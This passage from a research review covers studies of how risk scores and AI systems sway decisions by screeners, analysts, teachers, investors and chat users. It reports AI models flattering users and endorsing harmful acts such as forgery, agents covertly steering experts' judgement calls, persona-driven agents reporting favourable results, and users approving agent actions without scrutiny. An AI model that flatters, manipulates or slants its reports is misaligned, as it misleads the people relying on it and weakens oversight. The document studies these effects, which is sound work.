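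The outcomes of the investigations support the screeners' judgement. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for only 15% of the others. The share of all investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21% after the county started using the tool. The tool may not have caused this rise, because there was no comparison county. The decision to open a case is also another official's judgement rather than proof of harm to a child.

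The study found no sign that the tool widened racial gaps. The rate of investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. For reports where investigation should have been mandatory, the rate rose for both groups, by slightly more for white children. The rate for these reports did not vary with poverty in the family's neighbourhood. These results are reassuring about how screeners used the score, but they can't show whether the score is equally accurate for everyone, or whether people report some families to the hotline more readily than others.

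### Advice that fits a stereotype

Albright's findings suggest that officials may follow a score for some people and overrule it for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, using three Dutch experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants. People overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it. But they were more willing to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

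The pattern did not reappear in the largest experiment, whose participants were civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had led Dutch authorities to discriminate in childcare benefit cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The experiments are therefore evidence that selective adherence can happen, but weaker evidence that it is common in government offices.

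An average could hide selective adherence. Suppose a score flags 100 people in each of two ethnic groups and is wrong about 20 in each. An official follows 90% of the flags in one group and 60% in the other, but is no better at spotting wrong flags in one group than in the other. As a result, 18 people in the first group suffer from a wrong flag, compared with 12 in the second, although the score was wrong equally often about both. The official's overall rate of following flags, 75%, doesn't show this difference and could look like a sensible mixture of trust and doubt.

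### Whether officials should be free to overrule a score

De-Arteaga and colleagues use the case of Allegheny County to argue that officials need to be free to contradict a score, because any system can develop a fault and any statistical model will make mistakes. Figures from Dane County also support this freedom. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the commissioners required it in about 25%. Automating the decision would have made bail harsher, and there is no clear evidence that it would have identified more of the people who were later arrested.

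The case against discretion starts with decades of research in which statistical models predicted better than experts. People who see a model's predictions often do better than they would alone but still worse than the model, so some researchers want to automate such decisions completely. Discretion can also be unfair. In Kentucky, defendants with the same score had different outcomes depending partly on the county and their race. People who can overrule a score also don't necessarily do so in the right cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence that seeing the printout made commissioners better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

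Much depends on what the official knows that the score leaves out. The screeners had heard the call and could read the correct records. A judge who sees only the criminal record the score is based on has less reason to overrule it. The judge is also trying to predict behaviour, which people do badly.

A prediction is also only part of the decision. A screener may drop a high-scoring report because the agency investigated the same family last week. A judge may think a moderate risk of a missed court date does not justify weeks in jail for someone who has not been convicted. In a study, counting every overruled score as an error would misclassify both decisions.

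Agencies can also let staff overrule a score but make it harder to do so. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to drop a case that the score had marked for mandatory investigation, but not to investigate a family with a low score. This helps avoid missing a child in danger, but more of the harm from wrong scores falls on families who are wrongly flagged.

The screeners' experience may be harder to preserve than their authority. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who join the hotline after the score was introduced, and never learn to read a family's records without it, would correct its mistakes as well as their predecessors did. They suggest that the county may have to train new staff to use those records, to keep them from relying too much on the score.

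## Analysts who delegate work to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as code. An analyst who works with one delegates much more than a hotline screener who sees one score and decides what to do about one family. The agent can write and run the whole analysis, and along the way it recommends what to measure, which cases to compare and how to weight them. Experts can reasonably disagree about these choices, so researchers can't judge an analyst's decision by whether it was right.

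Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, measured an agent's influence on such choices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published their trial on 27 October 2026 with a summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*.

### The farm programme

Fifty professional analysts evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional cooperative's farms. All had experience in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what. They spent about an hour on the task with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity, then recommend whether the cooperative should extend it to all its farms or end it.

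*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that analysts faced during the work, each with two defensible options. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare | 92% |
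| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms only | 81% |

(Difference-in-differences compares how much enrolled farms changed over time with how much the others changed. Levels adjustment compares the productivity of the two groups after allowing for other differences between them.)

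Such choices of measure can reverse a recommendation. In an invented example, a cooperative is deciding whether to extend a programme that advises farmers. The advice raises crop yields per hectare by 5% but raises operating costs by 4%, so yield per dollar of cost rises by only about 1%. A cooperative that wants a gain of at least 3% would extend the programme based on yield per hectare but end it based on yield per dollar. Weighting can matter as much. Suppose 80% of the farms are small and gain 6%, while the other 20% are large, gain 1% and grow four-fifths of the crop. The average gain per farm is 5%, but total production rises by 2%.

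For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to misrepresent the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the analysts suspected that the agent's position came from the researchers.

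### Why the baseline is 50%

Suppose 90% of analysts would choose yield per hectare whatever their agent recommended. By coin flip, half of them get an agent that favours yield per hectare, and 90% of that half agree with it. The other half get an agent that favours yield per unit of cost, and only 10% of them agree. Overall agreement is 50%, and it would be 50% however popular either option was. Agreement reliably above 50% therefore has to come from the agent's influence.

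Across the four choices, the analysts went with the agent 86% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express this as a difference of 72 percentage points, since an option's share was about 86% when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, analysts would have chosen differently in about 72% of decisions had the coin flip gone the other way. In the other 28%, they would have made the same choice either way, and the agent happened to favour that choice half the time.

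The 86% measures how much of the analysis depended on the coin. It is not a rate of overreliance, because overreliance requires a right answer for the person to abandon.

### Analysts who had already taken a side

Many of the analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analysts had taken a position, and that in 39% the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

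Analysts who delegate work to an AI agent may be especially easy to mislead. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could say that they didn't know. When they saw a deliberately wrong AI suggestion, far fewer said they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely reduced the effect.

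Some of the analysts in the farm trial had stated a preference first. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% figure is a useful comparison because people sometimes change their minds during an analysis for reasons unrelated to the agent.

The 60% probably rests on few decisions. Fifty people making four choices each gives 200 decisions, and the analysts could have answered first in only about 46 of them. The coin flip would have made the agent disagree with them in roughly half of those. Even so, the gap between 60% and 6% is too large to be due to chance. The 60% is also surprisingly close to the 58% and 67% in Holbrook's drone simulations, where people had only a fading memory to go on, since the analysts had the data in front of them and many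 had years of training.

### The final recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favour extending or ending the programme. The agent's preference had a weaker effect here. Extending the programme was recommended by 54% of the analysts whose agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% of those whose agent favoured ending it.

TecnoAndroid reports two tests of the effect on the overall recommendation, which could also be to prolong the programme. The simple comparison gives a p-value of 0.037. The researchers' main model, which adjusts for some of the analysts' characteristics, gives 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both tests are one-sided, so they count only chance results in the direction the researchers predicted. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, putting both above 0.05.

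The main model's estimate for the effect of the agent's last piece of advice is 17 percentage points, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 40. The advice may have had no effect, or it may have changed more than a third of the recommendations. The researchers also measured how often people recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The agent's preference raised this by 23 percentage points, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

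By this stage, the analysts could compare their estimate of the productivity gain with the threshold the task gave for justifying the programme, which was 3 to 4% according to Obozrevatel. But their estimate depended on the four earlier choices, and in most of those they had taken the option the agent favoured. Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme using only the options the agent had favoured in those four choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, so the result needs to be replicated with new participants. Still, the agent could influence the final recommendation through the earlier choices, even if analysts ignored its final advice.

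### Whether accepting a good argument is deference

Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. In at least one answer, 77% repeated one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15%, seven or eight people, mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more credit.

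The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it seems. Someone who has to explain why they chose difference-in-differences will naturally give a reason for the method, not say where they heard it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. The ownership ratings are more informative, because that question covered the agent.

People misjudge what influences their work even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The listing prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as strongly as they influenced students' valuations. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

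TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sensible argument does not mean giving up one's autonomy. That seems right for any single choice. An analyst new to farming can sensibly agree to measure yield per hectare after hearing a good reason for it and knowing of none against it. People often follow colleagues' advice in the same way, and the trial had no group with a human adviser, so it can't show whether analysts follow an AI more readily than a person.

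The coin flip weakens the objection for the analysis as a whole. Most of the analysts who accepted the case for one option would have accepted the case for the other if the coin had landed differently. Someone who weighs both cases should usually reach the same conclusion whichever option the agent argues for, unless the two are evenly balanced. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so most analysts heard one good argument and had nothing to compare it with. The trial can't show which analysts the argument persuaded and which simply let the agent proceed.

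An analyst who truly has no preference loses nothing by adopting the agent's, but the client may. A cooperative that pays an expert for a recommendation takes the expert's signature as a sign that the expert weighed the alternatives, when a coin toss had decided most of the choices.

The analysts' confidence would not have warned the client either, because those who followed the agent on every choice were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, an experiment on business strategy, people who developed a strategy with AI became more confident in it and raised their estimates of its success. Experts rated the strategies modestly better on average when people used a general AI assistant, but no better on average when they used a system of three specialised assistants, although experienced managers did benefit from that system.

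### How far the trial can be trusted

The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to make their effect measurable. An ordinary agent might mention both options or argue less firmly for one. The 86% figure is therefore good evidence that analysts will follow an agent that takes a side, but it doesn't reliably show how often they follow agents in everyday work.

The study also used one task, synthetic data, a single model, and participants who knew the methods but not the subject. Almost a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agricultural economist who had argued about yield measures for a decade would presumably be harder to influence.

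Everyone in the trial had an agent with a preference, but 11 other analysts chose to work without AI. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Mediafax notes that the analysts without AI had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference in errors. If random assignment produced a similar gap, an organisation might reasonably accept some steering on defensible choices in return for fewer outright errors.

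Anthropic was studying its own product, and it chose the task, the model and the instructions. The result isn't clearly favorable to the company, but researchers elsewhere should repeat the trial with other companies' agents. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after 17 of the 50 participants had started. The late registration hardly matters for a 72-point effect. It matters more for the final recommendation, where the result is statistically significant under one reasonable analysis but not under another.

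### Teachers who review a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with teachers that, unlike the farm trial, had a right answer and a human source for comparison. The teachers saw identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. Some read that a person had given the mark, and others that an AI had. The researchers separately varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, then measured how unfair it remained after the teachers revised it.

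Monash Business School's press release *AI blind spot* describes a study in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece reviewed marks labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. They corrected lenient marks at similar rates under both labels. But they were less likely to correct a harsh mark when they believed it came from an AI, and the remaining unfairness was 22% larger. The press release does not give the baseline. If teachers left a colleague's harsh mark 10 points too low, for example, they would have left the AI's about 12 points too low.

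Only the label differed, so better arguments or better marking by the AI can't explain the gap. Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. That would fit the results, but the experiment varied the label and the direction of the error, not teachers' views of strict markers. The result is also a reason not to treat trust in AI as a single quantity, since an experiment with only lenient errors would have found no effect of the label.

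*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) points to the same mismatch between stated trust and behaviour seen in Skitka's students and the airline pilots. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. This may be consistent with the aircraft-identification survey, in which people with a slight background in AI relied on it most, because someone can be confident with technology and still know only a little about AI. The findings about teachers are correlations, so other differences between them could also be responsible.

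### Approvals and the shortage of attention

An AI agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and many systems ask the user to approve each one. Anthropic says that its users sometimes stop paying attention to these repeated requests. The company is describing its own product and does not say how often this happens, but it is what one would expect from the research on complacency. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions has had little practice at refusing one, so supervising an agent becomes a little like supervising a self-driving car that rarely fails.

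Anthropic responded with a mode in which Claude Code presents its whole plan for the user to edit or approve before it acts. This moves the user's attention from individual steps to the overall strategy. In the farm analysis, the analyst would see the decisions that matter, the measure and the method, since both belong in a plan. But a plan that proposes yield per hectare may not list yield per dollar as an alternative, so the analyst could read every line and still not realize there was a choice.

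Turner, a data scientist, worries that a finished analysis with correct code and calculations can look sound even if its author barely considered the judgement calls behind it. A reviewer who checks only for mistakes would approve any of the farm analyses that relied on defensible choices, including two that made opposite recommendations.

Anthropic's data on its own staff, reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, suggest that employees have little time for thorough checking. By August 2026, the interactive agents that an employee directed were working six times as many hours as the employee. Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

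In an hour-long session, that means the agent works for 12 minutes and waits for its user for 48. A manager who sees this figure may conclude that people should answer faster, and the quickest answer is to approve. But the figure doesn't show that anyone is checking carefully during those 48 minutes, because an agent also waits while its user is at lunch. A company that builds AI agents probably uses them more than almost anyone else, so its staff may not be typical of other offices.

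Customer data also have limits. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of agent activity on Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, so the totals largely reflect how programmers work. Programmers can often test whether an agent's work functions, but the analysts could not have run a test to decide which farms to count. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations. Three independent groups did that research, but they used Anthropic's data. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the records of how people use these systems, and that they often publish answers to their own questions rather than those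 of outside researchers.

### Many teams with the same agent

The farm trial assigned each agent's preference by coin flip, so the agents pushed different analysts in different directions. Agents in ordinary use have no such assignment. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. Teams that consult the same model would therefore mostly get the same recommendations.

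This could remove a useful warning. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* notes that human researchers who analyse the same data can reach substantially different conclusions. Their disagreement shows readers how much depends on the analysts' choices. In the earlier example of the invented farms, yield rises by 5% per hectare and 1% per dollar. If ten teams chose between these measures independently and with no preference, about five would report each figure, and the cooperative would learn that the answer depends on the measure. There is only about a 2% chance that nine or more teams would choose the same one.

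Suppose all ten teams use the same agent, which favours yield per hectare, and each team has an 86% chance of following it. The chance that nine or more report the 5% gain is then about 58%. The teams would appear to the cooperative to confirm one another, but most of their agreement would come from the agent's bias. Adding teams would not help, because the same bias would affect all of them and would not average out.

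The 86% comes from an agent with strengthened preferences, so the real convergence could be weaker. Shared habits also make results easier to compare, for example when everyone measures productivity the same way, and professional training taught people to make the same choices long before agents existed. Few research teams may be affected so far. In an Anthropic survey of quantitative social scientists, only 20% had adopted coding agents, though researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use them.

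Using several different models would restore some variety. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three commercial agents the same samples of financial data and asked whether a signal could help investors time their trades. The researchers used three versions of the instructions that differed by a single sentence. One version said that earlier research had found a real signal, one said that timing was very unlikely to work, and one left the sentence out.

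| Agent | Found a signal after the sceptical sentence | With no added sentence | After the optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Without an added sentence in the instructions, the model Terra found a signal in 68% of the samples, and the model Sol found one in 38% of the same samples. A team's choice of model could therefore determine its conclusion. The added sentence mattered about as much as the choice of model, and the optimistic version led to more positive conclusions even in samples that contained no signal. If an analyst mentions a hunch in the first instruction, the agent may report it as a finding even when the data don't support it.

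*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) traced how such a slant enters an analysis. The researchers gave agents opposing personas and recorded every step. The agents explored different analyses, and the gap between them widened with each round. They then tended to report the results that suited their persona. Two agents that obtained essentially the same negative estimate interpreted it differently. Readers of the final reports would not see the analyses the agents had tried and left out.

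## People who ask a chat assistant what to do

The analysts in the farm trial had the data in front of them, but when someone asks a chat assistant about a quarrel, the assistant has only that person's account, which usually gives one side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

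Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Earlier researchers mostly tested whether a model would accept a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France, but Cheng and colleagues looked at whether it would approve of the user as a person. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the user's words but still tells them what they probably hoped to hear.

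### How readily assistants take the user's side

The researchers gave 11 models three kinds of prompt and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would make it about 87%. These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests, so the 87% is a share of those replies, not of all replies.

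The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the top comment said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one case, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

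The third set described potentially harmful actions, including deception and forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. These tests ran between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for current assistants. The findings on how such replies affect people should stay accurate for longer.

### What agreement did to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues measured those effects in three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined they were the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. Some read GPT-4o's real reply, which took the poster's side. Others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to argue that the poster was in the wrong, as the top human comment did.

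In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a live assistant for eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, there were two versions of the assistant, both GPT-4o with hidden instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other had to treat them as the opposite. The table shows the estimated effect of the agreeing version compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

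| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

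Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After disapproving advice 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after agreeing advice.

Changing the assistant's tone from neutral and machine-like to warm and chatty, while keeping the content the same, had no detectable effect on how people judged the dispute. Telling people that a human had written the reply didn't change its effect on their judgement either, although they trusted the supposed human more and rated the advice more highly. A label saying "written by AI" may therefore lower people's opinion of the advice without reducing its influence.

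The agreeing replies mentioned the other person or their perspective less often than the disapproving ones did. This difference could explain why people became less willing to make amends, but the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis and did not test it separately.

### Approval compared with disapproval

None of the three experiments had a neutral comparison, so it is hard to say how much harm the agreement did. In the live chat, the reported 25% difference implies that people rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the agreeing assistant and 4.2 after the disapproving one. If they would have said 4.7 without any conversation, each assistant moved their rating by half a point. If they would have said 5.2 anyway, the agreement had no effect and the criticism caused the whole gap.

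Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. They say people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so a neutral assistant would not easily have solved the problem. A group that had no conversation, or talked to a friend, would have been more useful.

It is also unclear who was in the right in the real conflicts. The disapproving assistant had to find fault with everyone, so some people may have become willing to apologise for things that were not their fault. The imagined disputes can be judged against a better standard, the verdict of the Reddit forum, but participants had nothing personal at stake in them. All three experiments measured people's intentions shortly after one exchange, and nobody checked whether they went on to apologise.

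The preference for the agreeing assistant matters because companies partly train models on users' ratings, and training can produce more agreement if users rate it more highly. Users may not recognise that they are rewarding agreement, since people described the agreeing assistant as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. But these experiments compared flattery with blanket disapproval, so they don't show that users would prefer flattery to tactful honesty.

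Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got some answers in favor and others against. People who read one of these answers tended to agree with it when judging a similar dilemma, even if they knew a chatbot had written it. They also underestimated how much it influenced them. The model is long out of date, but as with the coin flip in the farm trial, the direction of the advice was unrelated to the merits of the case.

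### When an answer is always at hand

An assistant can also change whether people give an answer at all, as in the five experiments with wrong AI suggestions mentioned alongside the farm trial. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose these questions because the model almost always got them wrong. Such minor details seldom appear in online text, so the model tended to invent them.

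The model answered live in the first experiment, and the later ones used saved answers. In the fifth, these appeared on screen without anyone asking. The last three experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
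|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | 36% | 6% | | |
| Second, a replication (310) | 44% | 3% | | |
| Third (812), no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843), no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853), no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The remaining answers were wrong, so in the fourth experiment without payment, people without AI got 40% of answers wrong and people with it got 87% wrong.

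People in the third experiment also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 among those without AI and 75.9 among those with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Payment made people more careful. In the fourth experiment, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, gave more right answers and declined to answer somewhat more often. But the gap between people with and without AI hardly narrowed. Under this payment rule, answering paid off only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. Without AI, 46% of the answers people gave were right, so they lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. With AI, only 17% were right, and people lost about 36 cents.

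Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But participants had no obvious way of knowing that. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to an assistant like that has some reason to repeat its answer instead of saying "I don't know". The experiments therefore show what happens when a reasonable expectation turns out to be false, but not how often this happens. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

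Without payment, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with the AI. This drop is harder to excuse, because they must have given up some right answers of their own for the AI's. Using it only to fill gaps in their knowledge would not have lowered their score.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to reply. The experiments fit that idea but don't test it. No group saw a hesitant answer, or the same answer from another person, so a wrong answer on a slip of paper might have had the same effect.

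### Advice fitted to the user's life

Assistants can also use what they have stored about a user. In June 2026, ChatGPT began letting people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested whether this kind of personal detail changes decisions when the recommendation stays the same.

Researchers had 240 American investors rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The companies were real, but the researchers removed their names and supplied arguments for and against each one, so several rankings were defensible. They assigned the AI each of the six possible rankings in turn, regardless of what the participant had chosen, and told it to argue for that ranking as its own view.

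Half the participants got an AI that adapted its style to their personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. Separately, half got an AI that tied every reply to a fact about their life, such as their job, age, income or household.

Participants were clearly more likely to change their ranking with the personal facts (59%) than without them (35%). The adapted style had a smaller effect (53% against 41%), which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

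The distance between two rankings is the total number of places the companies have to move to turn one into the other. Swapping the top two companies gives a distance of 2, and reversing the whole order gives 4. Participants started an average of 2.65 from the AI's ranking. They moved 1.48 towards it with the personal facts (about 56% of the average starting distance) and 0.98 without them (about 37%). Someone who reshuffled the companies at random would, on average, end up about as far from the AI's ranking as they began, so these shifts are not just a by-product of reconsidering.

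The facts about the participants were true but had played no part in choosing the recommendation. If the rotation had produced the opposite ranking, the AI would have linked the same job and income to that ranking. A good financial adviser uses a client's circumstances to decide what to recommend, but an assistant can use them merely to make a recommendation more appealing, and the client may not be able to tell the difference from the reply.

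Participants who heard about their own circumstances felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. (With 240 people, the study could have missed a small difference in ratings.)

However, the personal facts made no detectable difference to how likely participants said they were to invest in each company, so they may have changed only the order of a list. Rahman and colleagues also cite larger studies of AI persuasion, in which tailoring a message to the reader mattered less than supplying relevant facts and evidence.

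### Which source people see first

Online shops and search engines now often put an AI summary above the material it summarises. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this placement on 278 people who considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after seeing its Amazon page, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and a third time after seeing the other source.

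The researchers reversed judgements in Amazon's summary of each product to make a positive and a negative version. They paired these with positive or negative sets of real reviews, so the summary and the reviews sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted.

The summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and by about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones. When shown first, a negative summary lowered the rating by about 1.5 points and a positive one raised it by about 0.3, perhaps partly because the product page had already made a good impression.

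This is a form of anchoring, and it appears to be correctable, since people revised their opinion after reading the reviews. But the experiment required everyone to read them. Outside it, people may never correct their first impression, since those who see an AI summary in their search results are less likely to click on the links below it, according to research cited by Wang and colleagues.

The study also reports that people underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. In about 28% of cases, the summary moved a person's rating more than the reviews did, but the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. People made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases.

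Some of that gap may come from how the researchers measured influence. Suppose someone reads a damning summary and lowers their rating by two points, then reads four damning reviews and keeps the new rating. By this measure, the summary had all the influence, but the person could still reasonably say the reviews helped more because they confirmed the summary.

### When advice helped

Persuasive assistants can also correct mistaken beliefs. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI conversations tailored to each person reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months.

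For a field experiment in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen group of them an assistant that ran on GPT-4. This group could ask the assistant about any problem they faced. The researchers compared their revenues and profits with those of the entrepreneurs who didn't have it.

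The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant had no clear effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

According to Otis and colleagues, the stronger and weaker owners differed in which of the AI's suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. The two groups asked similar things and received similar advice, and the researchers found no sign that the stronger owners' questions or answers were better. The HBS AI Institute asks whether an owner who gets five ideas from an AI and picks the wrong one is better off than with no AI at all.

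The same price cut can help one business and hurt another. Suppose two shops both sell an item for 100 shillings, and an assistant advises each to cut the price by 10%. The first shop pays 50 for the item, so its profit on each sale falls from 50 to 40, and it needs to sell 25% more to earn what it did before. The second pays 80, so its profit falls from 20 to 10, and it needs to sell twice as many. An owner who knows these figures can turn the idea down and try another from the list.

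The example also suggests a rival explanation. Weaker businesses may have had fewer good options because they lacked the cash for new stock or the profit margin for a promotion. Their owners would have carried out different advice even if their judgement was as good as that of other owners. The trial randomly assigned the assistant, but not the owners' circumstances or choices, so it can't fully separate the two explanations.

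Inexperienced endoscopists, by contrast, found more polyps when AI helped them. They could look at the spot the AI had marked and see at once whether anything was there. A shop owner can't check a suggestion this way, and may only find out that it was bad after paying for it.

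## What the cases share and where they differ

Machines influenced people's decisions in all eight settings, though by very different amounts and sometimes for the better.

| Setting | What the machine does | Can people check it in time? | Who decides | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | A robot points to an exit | Hardly | The person escaping | People follow, even after seeing it fail | Limited: small groups, no group without a robot |
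| War | Classifies or recommends targets | Sometimes, often within a minute | An operator, or the machine unless someone stops it | People give up right answers | Good for civilians in simulations, thin for soldiers |
| Driving | Steers and brakes | Only if already watching | The car, unless the driver steps in | People watch less and take over late | Good on takeovers, poor on overall safety |
| Medical images | Marks or rates findings | Usually | A radiologist or endoscopist | More cancers found, some right readings overturned | Strong for breast screening, weak on lost skill |
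| Treatment and diagnosis | Labels patients, suggests diagnoses | Often only after treatment | A physician | Wrong advice does harm, good advice often goes unused | Fair: randomised trials, mostly with invented patients |
| Courts and child protection | Scores people's risk | The records, but not the prediction | A judge or call screener | Small shifts towards the score | Fairly strong, but from few places |
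| Office analysis | An AI agent does the work | The calculations, but not the judgement calls | The analyst | Analysts adopt the agent's choices | Strong for one task and an agent told to take sides |
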